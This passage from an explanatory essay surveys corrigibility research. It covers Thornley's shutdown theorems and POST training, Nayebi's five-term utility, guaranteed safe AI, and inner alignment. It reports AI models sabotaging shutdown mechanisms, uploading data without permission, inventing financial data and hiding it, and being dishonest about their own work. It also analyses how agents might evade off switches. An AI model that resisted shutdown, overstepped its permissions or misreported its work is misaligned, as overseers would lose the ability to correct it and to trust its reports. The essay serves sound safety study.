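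The assumption that agents maximise expected utility is controversial too. In the discussion *why corrigibility is hard and important iabied resources*, one commenter says that MIRI's work on corrigibility considers only expected-utility maximisers and gives only weak arguments for doing so. Another says that the axioms behind expected utility don't describe people, companies, states or language models well, partly because they ignore the resources that computation requires. A defender replies that the theorems based on these axioms are still the best available about rational agents, and that ignoring their implications because they are incomplete would be a mistake, as it would be with Newton's theory of gravity. Someone else adds that an AI that doesn't maximise expected utility might be even harder to design, because its builders would have less theory to work from.

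Yudkowsky says the agent need not be an ideal reasoner in every respect. He thinks human-level reasoning about its own future learning would be enough, and perhaps even less. The estate example supports him, since an AI needs only a little arithmetic to see that it can't finish a lake after being switched off. But the AI also has to care about the finished lake in the way the argument assumes, and a system trained on examples of people accepting correction might not.

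Experiments with language models have not yet settled the matter. Palisade Research found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through simple maths problems. The researcher Neel Nanda reports that the models seemed confused about their task, and that the sabotage stopped when the prompt said that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing. A Palisade employee objects in the same discussion that this doesn't explain why models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions, or why they resisted more when the instructions came from the developer instead of the user. Neither account directly tests Yudkowsky's argument, because these models weren't built to update an explicit distribution over utility functions.

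## Guarantees that do not rest on learning values correctly

An agent that has learned the wrong values may still be safe if people can reliably stop it, so Carey would like a guarantee to depend on one small, verified shutdown module.

Suppose a delivery robot has a relay that cuts the power to its motors when it receives a radio signal. Engineers can inspect the wiring, prove that the relay's few lines of code are correct, and send the signal a thousand times to see whether the robot stops. They don't need to know what the robot believes about human values. But their proof covers only what happens when the signal arrives. A capable robot could wait in a tunnel with no reception, or hand its parcel to another robot that has no relay. Either move would resemble the detour in Carey's games.

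The guarantee therefore also assumes that no other part of the robot bypasses the module. Elliott Thornley wants to train agents that have no reason to bypass it. Aran Nayebi gives them a stronger reason not to. The guaranteed safe AI research programme requires a proof that the agent's behaviour stays within set limits. None of these approaches needs an agent that interprets evidence about human values correctly, but each relies on another idealised component instead.

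### Which preferences lead an agent to the button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers only an agent's preferences between trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. He doesn't assume that the agent has learned anything about people, or even that it has a utility function.

Take an AI research assistant whose goal is to discover facts, and suppose its owner may press its shutdown button at the next step. If the assistant leaves the button alone, the owner presses it with probability *g*. The assistant can also try to prevent this, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to bring it about, which raises the probability to *h*. If *P* is what follows when the owner presses the button and *U* is what follows when she doesn't, an action that makes the probability of pressing *p* gives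 the lottery

$$pP+(1-p)U$$

Thornley's First Theorem says that an assistant that prefers *U* to *P* will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers *P* to *U* will reliably try to cause it. For example, suppose the assistant finds 10 facts if it stays on and 4 if it doesn't, and that *f*, *g* and *h* are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Preventing the pressing yields 9.4 facts on average, leaving the button alone yields 7, and causing the pressing yields 4.6. The theorem doesn't need such numbers, but it does need six conditions:

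- The assistant's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would choose next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- If it likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
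- It prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X* and a lower chance of *Y*.

To keep the assistant away from the button, designers have to break one of these conditions or make sure it has no preference between *U* and *P*. Some of the conditions are hard to give up. For instance, an assistant that never thought one step ahead would be of little use.

The obvious approach is to break the third condition by training the assistant to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that this would give people enough assurance. Trainers can penalise the assistant for blocking someone's path to the button, but it could also mislead or threaten that person, build a decoy button, or create a version of itself that ignores the button. If the assistant behaves well in training, nobody can yet tell whether it has learned a general aversion to manipulation or only an aversion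 to the methods the trainers thought of. Nor can they tell whether the aversion is strong enough to hold when the assistant has an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried by the theorem. He describes his dog picking up something disgusting, which it would rather eat but drops when asked. Similarly, an agent that would rather stay on might still prefer to stop once somebody asks it to. Thorstad also points out that arguments from shutdown resistance to an existential catastrophe must also assume that agents would resist even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. That assumption needs its own defence, because a catastrophe would badly set back many goals.

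The dog example shows that an agent can prefer to carry on and still obey. It doesn't address Thornley's practical worry, because a dog that drops things when told to in the park may still run off with a roast chicken.

### Giving up completeness

Designers might instead try to make the assistant indifferent to shutdown. Thornley's Second Theorem shows why this is difficult if the assistant's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

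Suppose the assistant can discover 0 to 5 facts before shutdown, whether shutdown comes early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in each case. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 3 with a late one, it must prefer 4 with a late shutdown to 3 with an early one. It can therefore be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. There are 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome, and the assistant can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down and, by the First Theorem, it then has a reason to interfere.

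Under the Third Theorem, patient agents will also sacrifice immediate gains to interfere with the shutdown button. If the assistant would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it should also be willing to give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

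Both of these theorems assume completeness. Without it, an agent's preferences can have gaps, like the one between a life as a doctor and a life as a musician. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two trajectories of different lengths. The assistant would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both trajectories ended on Tuesday, or both on Friday, but would have no preference between any Tuesday outcome and any Friday one. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

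Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions together imply a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Suppose the assistant will find 4 facts if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, each with probability 0.5. By spending some of its time guarding the button, it can cut the probability of an early shutdown to 0.1, but it will then find only 3 facts or 9. An ordinary maximiser guards the button, because that raises the expected number of facts from 7 to 8.4. A neutral assistant leaves the button alone, because guarding it would mean finding fewer facts at each trajectory length.

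This reasoning doesn't depend on the assistant having good values. An agent that wanted paperclips would leave the button alone for the same reason. The proposal needs a training method that produces these unusual preferences and makes them hold in situations the trainers never tried.

Even a perfectly neutral agent may interfere if doing so requires no sacrifice or brings some other benefit. It would behave like Bob, who takes the battery from Alice's transmitter because it gets him to the bridge sooner. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a 2026 write-up of experiments on POST, also concedes that POST alone doesn't stop an agent from building sub-agents that resist shutdown. It argues that exact copies would be neutral too, while creating a capable helper with different preferences would require difficult training of its own. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide such a project,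 so people would probably notice it.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) report early tests of a way to train for POST. Simple agents move around a grid, collect coins, and can press a button that delays their shutdown. The agent repeats what looks like the same grid 32 times, and coins earn less reward the more often it has already chosen the same trajectory length. Suppose the penalty factor is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long trajectory three times and the short one once. An equally good performance then earns 0.9², or 0.81, times as much on the long trajectory as on the short one. The agent's best policy is to pick each length about half the time and collect as much as it can.

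The later write-up also describes tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on questions that offered a good and a bad option for each length. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 0.995 and Llama 0.789. After training, these probabilities fell to 0.487 and 0.502 on new tasks, and both models almost always avoided the bad options.

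A harder test offered gambles like the research assistant's, in which influencing shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score for each possible length. None of the training questions had this form. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterwards for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. Influencing shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half the questions before training, and on at most about 1% afterwards.

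That is encouraging for preferences that carried over to a new kind of question, but a neutral agent should never give anything up to influence shutdown. An agent that did so with probability 0.3 on each occasion would have about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten occasions. The models also chose from short lists of labelled options, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they had to discover for themselves that they could interfere.

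In a control test, influencing shutdown improved the score for every length, as the battery does for Bob. Qwen usually favoured influencing shutdown here, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant, which contradicts the theory but is arguably what an operator would want.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems perform worse. In the grid experiments, agents trained for POST scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness in new grids than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning algorithm. This seems to be evidence against a high tax, but the measure only compares an agent with the best it could do given the trajectory length it chose. In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before an early shutdown or one worth 4 if it delays. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 3 on average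 and gets the maximum usefulness score, while one that always delays collects 4. The researchers acknowledge that the total number of coins would better match the usual meaning of usefulness. The loss arises when an agent can choose a length for certain, which it can't do in most jobs, so the tax might be smaller there.

### Five terms in strict priority

Nayebi takes the route that Thornley distrusts and makes the agent care directly about the off switch. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms,

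$$U_A=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

where each weight is positive and smaller than the one before it:

- $U_1$, deference, is +1 if the agent proposes its plan and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- $U_2$, switch access, is negative if the agent's action changes the expected chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
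- $U_3$, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, caution, is negative to the extent that the action changes a range of other quantities, such as how easily someone could still shut the agent down.
- $U_5$ is the agent's ordinary task.

The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. Suppose the weights are 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, and the task utility lies between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, it loses 100 points compared with waiting. It could gain at most 40 for truthfulness, 10 for caution and 2 for the task, so it waits. This comparison omits the switch-access term, as Nayebi's condition on the weights does, on the assumption that waiting leaves the switch as it was.

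Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible steps, and otherwise pursues its task. This holds no matter what the human and the agent each know or how unreliable the human is. A hotel-booking assistant following such a policy would ask Alice before booking even if it were 99.9% sure she wanted the room.

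This is an advantage over the original off-switch theorem, where an agent defers only if it has the right beliefs about people. A drawback is that a self-driving car built this way would wait for the toddler's approval. Nayebi still needs premises like Carey and Everitt's about the human's vigilance and the effects of stopping to guarantee that the human benefits on average.

### When the agent has to learn the terms

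In practice, an agent would probably have to learn these terms from data, and its planning would be imperfect. Nayebi's next theorem assumes that the learned total is never more than $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ from the true one, and that the agent's plan falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$. The probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or takes an irreversible step is then at most

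$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

The Δs are the margins by which the weights enforce the priorities. In the example, $\Delta_1$ is 100 − 52 = 48. If every irreversible step lowers the caution term by at least 0.5, the other margins are 28 and 3. Even with perfect planning, the bound then stays below 1% only if the learned total is within about 0.006 points of the true value, on a scale from −111 to 71.

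It must also do so for every possible history. In the abstract, Nayebi describes learning each term to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the *largest* error. A learned deference term could be right in a million ordinary conversations and badly wrong the first time the agent can copy itself to another computer. The theorem wouldn't apply to that term, even though its average error would be tiny.

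Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, in which the agent can also create sub-agents that inherit its five terms. Rewards one round later count for a fraction γ of their present value, and the theorem requires every margin to satisfy

$$\Delta_j>\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest size the weighted sum could have. Whatever weights the designers choose, the smallest margin is always less than a fifth of $B_{\max}$, and it follows that γ must be below 1/11. The agent therefore has to value a reward in the next round at less than an eleventh of the same reward now. By Thornley's standards, it is barely patient enough to be useful.

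The bound also grows rapidly with the number of rounds. Over ten rounds it multiplies the error by more than 2.5 billion, before accounting for the margins, so even a tiny error can push it above 1, where it guarantees nothing. The guarantee of benefit is weaker still, because it requires the average task utility in every safe situation to be at least as high as the maximum possible. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so the two must be equal, and the formula then allows no error. An agent of this design might still behave much better than the proof can show.

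The terms also need a reliable way to measure what they refer to. Scoring truthfulness requires comparing the agent's statements with the state of the world, some of which the agent can't see. An agent that says nothing also gets full marks for truthfulness, although its operator may need to know what it is planning. Scoring caution requires predicting what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and Nayebi suggests using separate monitors to estimate this. He says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models and the next step is to find ways to learn the terms.

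The guarantee also does not cover an agent whose terms an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. It is feasible to check a limited number of steps, so auditors could certify an agent for a fixed period and then check it again.

### A proof relative to a world model

Thornley and Nayebi both try to control what an agent prefers. Guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, instead asks for a proof about the effects of its behaviour. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI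 Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that such a guarantee may also be probabilistic. In symbols,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{M}(\text{the system's behaviour satisfies }\varphi)\ge 1-\delta$$

where *M* is the world model, φ is the specification and δ is the risk that people are willing to accept.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 6 cm an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 8 cm an hour. The specification requires the water to stay at or below the 100 cm mark. The system may set the gates in any way while the water is below 90 cm, but must open them fully at 90 cm or above. If the water starts below 90 cm, it can reach at most 96 cm before the gates open, and after that it falls by at least 2 cm an hour until it is back below 90 cm. The proof holds even if nobody understands how the system makes its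 other decisions.

If a fallen tree blocks a gate, the proof is still correct, but the reservoir may overflow. The specification may also be inadequate. It doesn't mention the village downstream, so the system could flood it while meeting the specification.

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols and can't establish that the symbols match the physical world. He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious dangers accurately enough. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a very good model of the human body. And a proof can't simply be supplied with a physical machine as it can with a theorem, because somebody has to keep checking that the machine still matches its description.

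In a published reply to critics, supporters accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the model, but argue that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as the reservoir model does by giving only a maximum inflow. Developers can also restrict the system to well-understood tasks, monitor whether events depart from the model, and hand control to a simpler backup if they do.

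The reply is convincing for the reservoir, where engineers have decades of rainfall records and a sensor can detect if the water is rising too fast. But allowing for more possibilities makes safety harder to prove. If the model allowed an inflow of 12 cm an hour for any length of time, no way of operating the gates could be proved safe. Dickson's objection is strongest for cases like the DNA sequence, where people would most like a guarantee but a model broad enough to be trustworthy might leave almost nothing that could be proved safe.

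One suggestion is the term "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved given certain assumptions. This name is better because it prompts readers to ask what the assumptions are, but the list may still be incomplete. For example, the researchers whose circuit turned into a radio receiver would not have thought to list the absence of nearby computers as an assumption.

### The research programmes in 2026

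The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. In late 2025 the agency moved away from its original plan for the programme's machine-learning strand and expanded the work on mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* is the second version of the programme's thesis.

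ARIA (2025) explains the new focus partly by speed, since AI may change society sooner than expected and researchers get feedback faster in information technology. It also cites an American military research programme that showed, a decade ago, how formal verification can make software meaningfully secure. AI might now make this cheaper and faster, which would help protect power grids and water systems from attack.

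The new focus also suits the method, because a program is already a system of symbols. The gap between a proof and the thing it describes is therefore much smaller for a program than for a human body. Securing the software that runs a water system would be valuable, but it is a more modest aim than proving that a powerful AI will do no harm in the world, and it would not answer Dickson's objection.

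Building world models of the physical world remains a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus* says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally, and that they refine these models as they act. It cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model differs from its environment. Such measurements could replace the assumption that the model is accurate with an estimate of its error, although an estimate from past data may not hold when the environment changes.

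### Checking the assumptions and living with mistakes

| Proposal | Ideal component | How people could check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's shutdown module | A system with no way round the module | Test the module and search for ways round it | People may be unable to stop the agent |
| Thornley's neutral agents | Training that removes preferences about trajectory length in every situation | Offer the agent costly ways to influence shutdown | The agent may resist or seek shutdown |
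| Nayebi's five terms | Terms that measure the right things in every history | Compare the scores with people's judgements, especially in unusual cases | The agent may give up everything else for a faulty term |
| Guaranteed safe AI | An accurate world model and an adequate specification | Compare predictions with events, and ask affected people to review the specification | The verifier may approve a harmful system |

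Most of these assumptions are easier to check than an evidence model for human values. People can see whether a relay cuts the power or whether the water rises faster than predicted, but they can't learn from watching Nadia buy coffee whether she would endorse the purchase on reflection. The shutdown module is the easiest to test, but ruling out every way around it gets harder as the agent becomes more capable. The tests of neutrality are similarly limited because they show only how the agent behaves in the choices someone has thought to offer it.

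Mistakes also have different consequences. If training makes an agent almost neutral about shutdown, it may give up a little to avoid being shut down but not a lot, so people could still be protected if interfering with shutdown required a large sacrifice. Nayebi's strict priorities leave less room for error. If the deference term counts a message to an abandoned inbox as asking for approval, and silence as consent, the agent gets the full deference score for acting without anyone's knowledge, and no lower term can outweigh that score.

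In guaranteed safe AI, surprising observations may expose a faulty world model, but they usually won't expose a faulty specification, because a village can flood exactly as the model predicted. A limit on the water level is easy to write down, but to forbid harm to anyone, the people writing the specification have to define harm, which is much the same problem that the designers of a value learner face.

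The proposals that rely on shutdown also need someone to notice a problem in time. A perfectly neutral agent with bad goals could leave its off switch alone and still open the reservoir's gates at night, while everyone who could press the switch is asleep.

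## What it takes to carry a guarantee over to a running system

Even if the proof for one of these designs is flawless, its developers still have to support the instantiation claim by showing that the machine they built matches the design. An engineer who writes a program line by line can compare the code with its specification. Developers of current AI systems can't do this, because they don't write the agent's behaviour themselves. They set up a training process and test what it produces. The resulting agent may pursue a goal they didn't intend, or pursue the right one with a flawed version of the component that the proof describes.

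### What training rewards and what the system learns

Training adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well on some objective, but networks with different goals can get the same score. Suppose developers reward a care-home robot for doing what each resident would want on reflection, and can measure this perfectly. In every training session, the resident's daughter is in the room and agrees with her mother. A robot that learns to serve the resident gets the same score as one that learns to serve the daughter. The two robots behave differently only later, when a daughter wants her mother to stay in bed and the mother wants to go out.

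Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard description of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They pointed out that a trained system may itself search for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. They called the task of making the two objectives match "inner alignment".

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) divides the alignment problem into reward misspecification, where the training objective doesn't capture what the developers intended, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system stops following the intended objective when its environment changes. Using a correct evidence model only to score behaviour during training solves reward misspecification but not goal misgeneralisation.

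Recent reports show trained agents doing things their developers didn't want. OpenAI published six such cases in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. In another, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases don't indicate how often its models do such things.

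The cases also don't show which of the two problems caused the behaviour. If the program that graded the model's work couldn't distinguish invented figures from real ones, the training objective rewarded making figures up. The developers could check by running the grader on the transcript. A high score would point to a faulty objective, and a low score would suggest that the model had learned something the objective didn't reward.

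What a system learns can also extend well beyond its training examples. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training on realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results on other subjects, and later harmful training eroded the good behaviour less. This is encouraging, but earlier work found that bad behaviour can spread in the same way. The benchmarks also measure how the model behaves when tested, and a robot that serves the visitor would pass any test in which the visitor and the resident agree.

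### Replacing an ideal component

If training produces the intended kind of agent, with an almost correct evidence model, it seems natural to expect almost ideal behaviour. Cryptographers have studied a similar hope about hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string that looks random.

To prove that a cryptographic scheme is secure, designers often imagine replacing its hash function with a random oracle, which answers each new question with a random string and each repeated question with the same string as before. Everyone can consult the oracle, including the attacker. When the designers build the scheme, they use an ordinary hash function and hope that the scheme remains secure.

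Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, begin with a simple case where replacing a random oracle with a hash function makes a secure program insecure. For any hash function *f* with, say, 256-bit outputs, we can write a program that holds a secret. When someone sends it a message *m*, the program queries the oracle on *m* and reveals the secret if the answer equals *f*(*m*). A random answer matches with probability $2^{-256}$, so the program is secure. But if we replace the oracle with *f*, the answer always matches, and the program reveals its secret to anyone who sends it a message.

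This program is designed to fail with one particular hash function. We could avoid that failure by choosing the function at random from a large family after the program is finished. However, Canetti and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that some encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle are insecure with *every* such family.

The scheme treats the attacker's message *x* as the description of a function $f_x$, and it reveals its key if the oracle's answer to *x* is $f_x(x)$. With a random oracle, any given *x* has only a negligible chance of meeting this condition. But a real hash function has a public description *s*. If the attacker sends *s*, the hash function's output is $f_s(s)$, so the condition is met and the scheme reveals its key. The full construction also needs a kind of short proof so that the scheme can quickly check claims about slow functions.

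Canetti and colleagues show how to turn practically any scheme that is secure with a random oracle into another that is just as secure with one but has no secure implementation. A proof that assumes the ideal component therefore can't by itself establish that a secure real version exists. They call the schemes they construct "unnatural", don't claim that any scheme in the literature has this flaw, and accept that the random oracle method seems useful in practice.

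A hash function can pass every ordinary test of randomness and still fail against someone who searches for inputs where it differs from a random oracle. Value learning is similar in one important respect, because a value learner searches for the action with the highest expected utility. An action may rank first because the learner's own evidence model overrates it, even if the learner isn't malicious.

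The analogy doesn't extend to the theorem's strongest claim. No program that people can write down and share can be a random oracle, but nobody has shown that a correct evidence model is similarly impossible. The schemes in the theorem are also designed to fail, whereas the designers of a value learner can make it robust to errors and limit how widely it searches. Cryptographers do have an easier problem in one respect, because they can define a random oracle exactly. The designer of a value learner has to specify what people would endorse on reflection before she can measure how far an evidence model is from the ideal.

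### When small errors stay small

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues study how a small error in a learned reward function can lead to a bad outcome. They consider a program that learns a reward function from data and then looks for the policy that scores best by that function. The learned function may have a low average error on the data and still lead to a policy with high regret, meaning one that scores far below the best policy on the true reward function.

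For example, suppose a hotel search assistant learns to score 1,000 listings from 0 to 1. It scores 999 of them perfectly, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The last listing is a fraud worth 0, which the assistant scores at 1. Its average error is only 0.001, but it books the fraud and loses 0.9. Adding another 1,000 correctly scored listings would halve the average error, but the assistant would still book the fraud.

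Fluri and colleagues prove that for any average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They also prove that if the data distribution covers every situation, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on how often the rarest situations appear in the data.

A bound on the *largest* error gives a simpler guarantee. Suppose the learned score $\hat R$ is never more than ε from the true score $R$. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the one with the highest learned score, then

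$$R(a^*)\le \hat R(a^*)+\varepsilon\le \hat R(\hat a)+\varepsilon\le R(\hat a)+2\varepsilon$$

so the agent loses at most 2ε. Nayebi's error bound also needs a limit on the largest error. The hotel assistant's largest error is 1, so this guarantee tells its owner nothing.

Designers can also stop the agent from straying far from the data. If it may choose each option at most *C* times as often as the option appears in the data, an average error of ε in the learned reward makes it at most 2*C*ε worse than the best policy under the same limit. With *C* = 10, the hotel assistant would book the fraud at most 1% of the time, and the bound is 0.02. But it could book the best hotel at most 1% of the time too. Language model training usually penalizes straying instead of setting a fixed limit. Fluri and colleagues show that regret can still be high with such a penalty, because a large enough error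 in the learned reward can outweigh it.

A further route is to keep correcting the agent while it works. Buhl and colleagues use a bound from Christiano for settings where no single decision matters much. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining and *T* the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to the order of

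$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

If a decision can cost at most £10 and the developers retrain the system every 100 decisions, the bound, ignoring the constant factor, is £1 million over a million decisions, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 10p per decision. The bound is useless if one decision can cause a catastrophe. It also assumes a perfect training objective, so it covers goal misgeneralisation but not a wrong evidence model. For example, if a program has mistaken Nadia's tiredness for a love of coffee, retraining would only train it further to bring her coffee.

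### An assistance game in Minecraft

For years, researchers had built assistance games only with small grids and about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for a much larger game, in which a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person knows what the finished house should look like, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Each correct change to a block gives both players 1 point, and each incorrect change takes 1 away.

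An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little. The researchers note that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

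Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which plans by simulating the results of different moves. Here those results depend on the unknown goal and on what the person does next, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and uses the predictions to plan. The network predicts the goal by estimating, for each location, the probability that each type of block belongs there.

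The assistant also needs a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people playing 18 games. The model that approximates Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions badly, with an error score of 12.2, compared with about 2 for models that imitated the recordings. It was also far too efficient, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which had an error score of 2.0 and finished 26%.

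With this simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. The researchers then tested both assistants with real people, who built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

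This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful agent on a fairly large problem. It meets some of the theory's premises much better than others:

| Premise | How far AssistanceZero meets it |
|---|---|
| There is a right utility function, and the human knows it | Fully, because the experimenters choose the goal and show it to the person |
| The agent considers the true goal possible | Any arrangement of blocks is possible, but it trained only on houses |
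| The model of human behaviour is correct | Approximately, on the evidence of 18 recorded games |
| The agent updates and plans exactly | Approximately, since exact methods are intractable |
| The two players follow the best pair of policies | No, because the assistant learns the best response to a fixed model of the person |
| The human can switch the agent off | The game has no off switch |

The experimenters' knowledge of the goal satisfies the first premise, and it also let them train the network on thousands of examples of building, each labeled with the correct goal. The designers of a value learner normally have no such labels, since nobody can supply a similar set of lives, each labeled with what the person would have endorsed on reflection.

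The experiment doesn't test the theorems about deference either. The assistant treats a broken block as evidence about the house, which it usually is. But because the assistant learned people's goals from houses with complete walls, it might be less helpful to someone who wanted to build a ruin.

### Agents that were not built as value learners

Today's language-model agents begin as networks that predict text. Developers then train them to imitate good answers and to produce responses that people or grading programs rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this training doesn't encourage an assistant to remain uncertain about what its user wants, and that rewarding each reply separately discourages it from asking questions. Such an agent may well act as if it were unsure, but it has no explicit set of candidate utility functions, with a probability for each, that an engineer could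 compare with a theorem's premises.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the report, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

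Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, may also go ahead without asking Alice. Because we know Rob's prior, we can calculate how often her answers must be wrong for it to stop asking. Nobody can do this for GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have gone ahead because it was too confident about what its users wanted, or because it had learned to finish tasks regardless of what they wanted. These explanations call for different remedies.

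Testing before release can also miss important problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI could learn from these failures because they happened under supervision and people could still stop the model.

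Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games instead. One language model would play a person with a task, another would try to help, and a third, which could see the task description, would judge whether the helper had succeeded. The helper would have a reason to ask questions and less to gain from fooling the simulated person. But two language models would take the place of the theory's ideal components, so the helper would learn to serve actual people only as far as the simulated person behaved like them and the judge assessed success as they would.

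### Writing the premises down

A safety case is a way to keep track of assumptions like these. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. In its 2024 safety case sketches, Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

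In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines concern how to train a model, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details:

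- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on their tasks, and check the training data for tasks that make this possible.
- They should track how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and block further progress above a set level.
- They should use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of its test environment.
- They should keep records that nobody can alter, and pause a run automatically if monitoring detects serious misbehaviour.

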